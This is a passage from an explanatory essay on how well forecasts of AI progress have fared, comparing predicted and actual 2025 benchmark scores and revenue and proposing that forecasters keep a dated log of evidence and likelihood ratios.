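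The superforecasters' problem seems to be specific to AI. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts overall on 38 questions from 2022 on subjects including AI, climate and pandemics. Sempere suggests in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that this is because people who forecast short-term events learn that things usually change slowly, and a habit of predicting no change earns good scores until something big happens.

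Todd graded his own forecasts, and the measures overlap because better models raise most of them at once. Epoch AI reviewed a broader set of forecasts for the end of 2025, which 421 people had made about a year earlier. Most respondents had heard of the survey through a newsletter and social-media posts about AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

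| Measure at end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

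These forecasters' predictions were too high on two questions. Some thought scores on the software test would climb especially fast because companies tuned their models to it. Some also expected job losses and safety fears to alarm the public far more than they did.

Progress has also been slower than in the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) raised their estimate of the actual pace from 65% of the scenario's to about 75% in July, as more data came in. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.

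Older forecasts have a mixed record. In 2016, 352 AI scientists forecast 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their answers "just right" overall. An Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and published research. Because forecasters have not always underestimated AI, one who moves every date earlier to correct for recent errors may overcorrect.

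Good short-term forecasts also don't show who is right about AGI. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate at short-term forecasting as those who expected them later. Someone can predict next year's benchmark scores well and still be wrong about how much those scores matter.

### Missed breakthroughs or underrated trends

Some errors did come from missing a breakthrough. In 2023, Jessica Taylor predicted that AI would probably still fail in 2025 at certain word puzzles that people find easy. The self-assessment in *2025 in AI predictions* marks this as false and attributes the error to underestimating progress, "especially from reasoning models".

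Todd made his forecasts after o1 and o3 were public, so missing that breakthrough can't explain his errors. He gives two other reasons. In early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. The same amount of progress that takes a score from 2% to 4% would take it from 10% to about 20%, but he had been expecting something closer to 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he reports that his forecasts then improved.

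The two sets of FrontierMath forecasts support this explanation. Around the start of 2025, forecasters in Epoch AI's review predicted the score for the end of that year almost exactly. Todd forecast months later, with more data, but expected a lower score than they did for a date a full year after theirs. A forecaster could therefore have done better than Todd without foreseeing a new method.

Other errors came from out-of-date figures. The survey's organisers told participants that the best Cybench score was 35%, but *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o1 had already reached 45%. The organisers also gave the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, when it was about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. The outdated revenue figure explains only part of the forecasting error, because many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure would still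 have given only $19.2 billion.

The cause is least clear in mathematics. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Models may have crossed that gap through steady improvement, or companies may have found methods they have not published.

This evidence suggests that forecasters in 2025 more often underrated a trend that a known breakthrough had made steeper than missed a new breakthrough. This fits the card experiment, because the steeper trend was strong evidence and people tend to underreact to strong evidence. But this conclusion depends heavily on one forecaster's account of his own mistakes, and few participants in the 2025 survey explained their answers. It was also reasonable for anyone who thought two trends equally likely to forecast halfway between them.

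### Keeping a log

Todd could diagnose his errors because he had written down numbers and dates. *We need Git for AI Timelines* proposes that forecasters record every change to a timeline and the reason for it, as programmers do with shared code. It criticizes "impressed" as too brief an explanation for one of the AI Futures Project's revisions.

An entry needs only a few lines. The numbers in this one are invented:

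| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 5 November 2026 |
| Event | Fully automated AI research by the end of 2030 |
| Evidence | METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace |
| Chance of such a finding | 45% if the event will happen, 25% if it won't |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.8 |
| Forecast | 40% before, 55% after |
| What would have moved it the other way | An estimate of 1.2x or less |
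| Review | 1 May 2027: has METR found the same at another company? |

The forecaster should write down the two chances before calculating the new forecast, because it is easy to pick a ratio that gives the answer one wanted. The chances should exclude anything the forecaster has already counted, such as Anthropic's own estimate in September. A finding should not move the forecast if no other finding could have moved it the other way.

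A log also makes the earlier example of overreaction easier to examine. The path from 40% to 55%, 35%, 60% and 45% implies four pieces of evidence, with ratios of about 1.8, 2.3, 2.8 and 1.8, that alternately raised and lowered the forecast. On the review date, the forecaster can ask whether each piece was that strong. If the card experiment is a good guide, many of the small ratios in a log will look too large in hindsight, and many of the large ones too small. After a few years, the log may also show enough movement in the forecast to run Augenblick and Rabin's test.

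AI systems can offer a second opinion on the likelihood ratios. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But estimating a likelihood ratio requires conditional forecasts, such as the chance of METR's finding if automated research is near, and Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the abilities that researchers still have to test.

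A log is useful only if its owner keeps it up to date. A member of the AI Futures Project was interested in the Git proposal's suggestion of more frequent updates but wary of the extra work. One compromise is to record strong evidence as soon as it appears and weigh small advances together once a quarter, which also reduces the risk of overreacting to each one.
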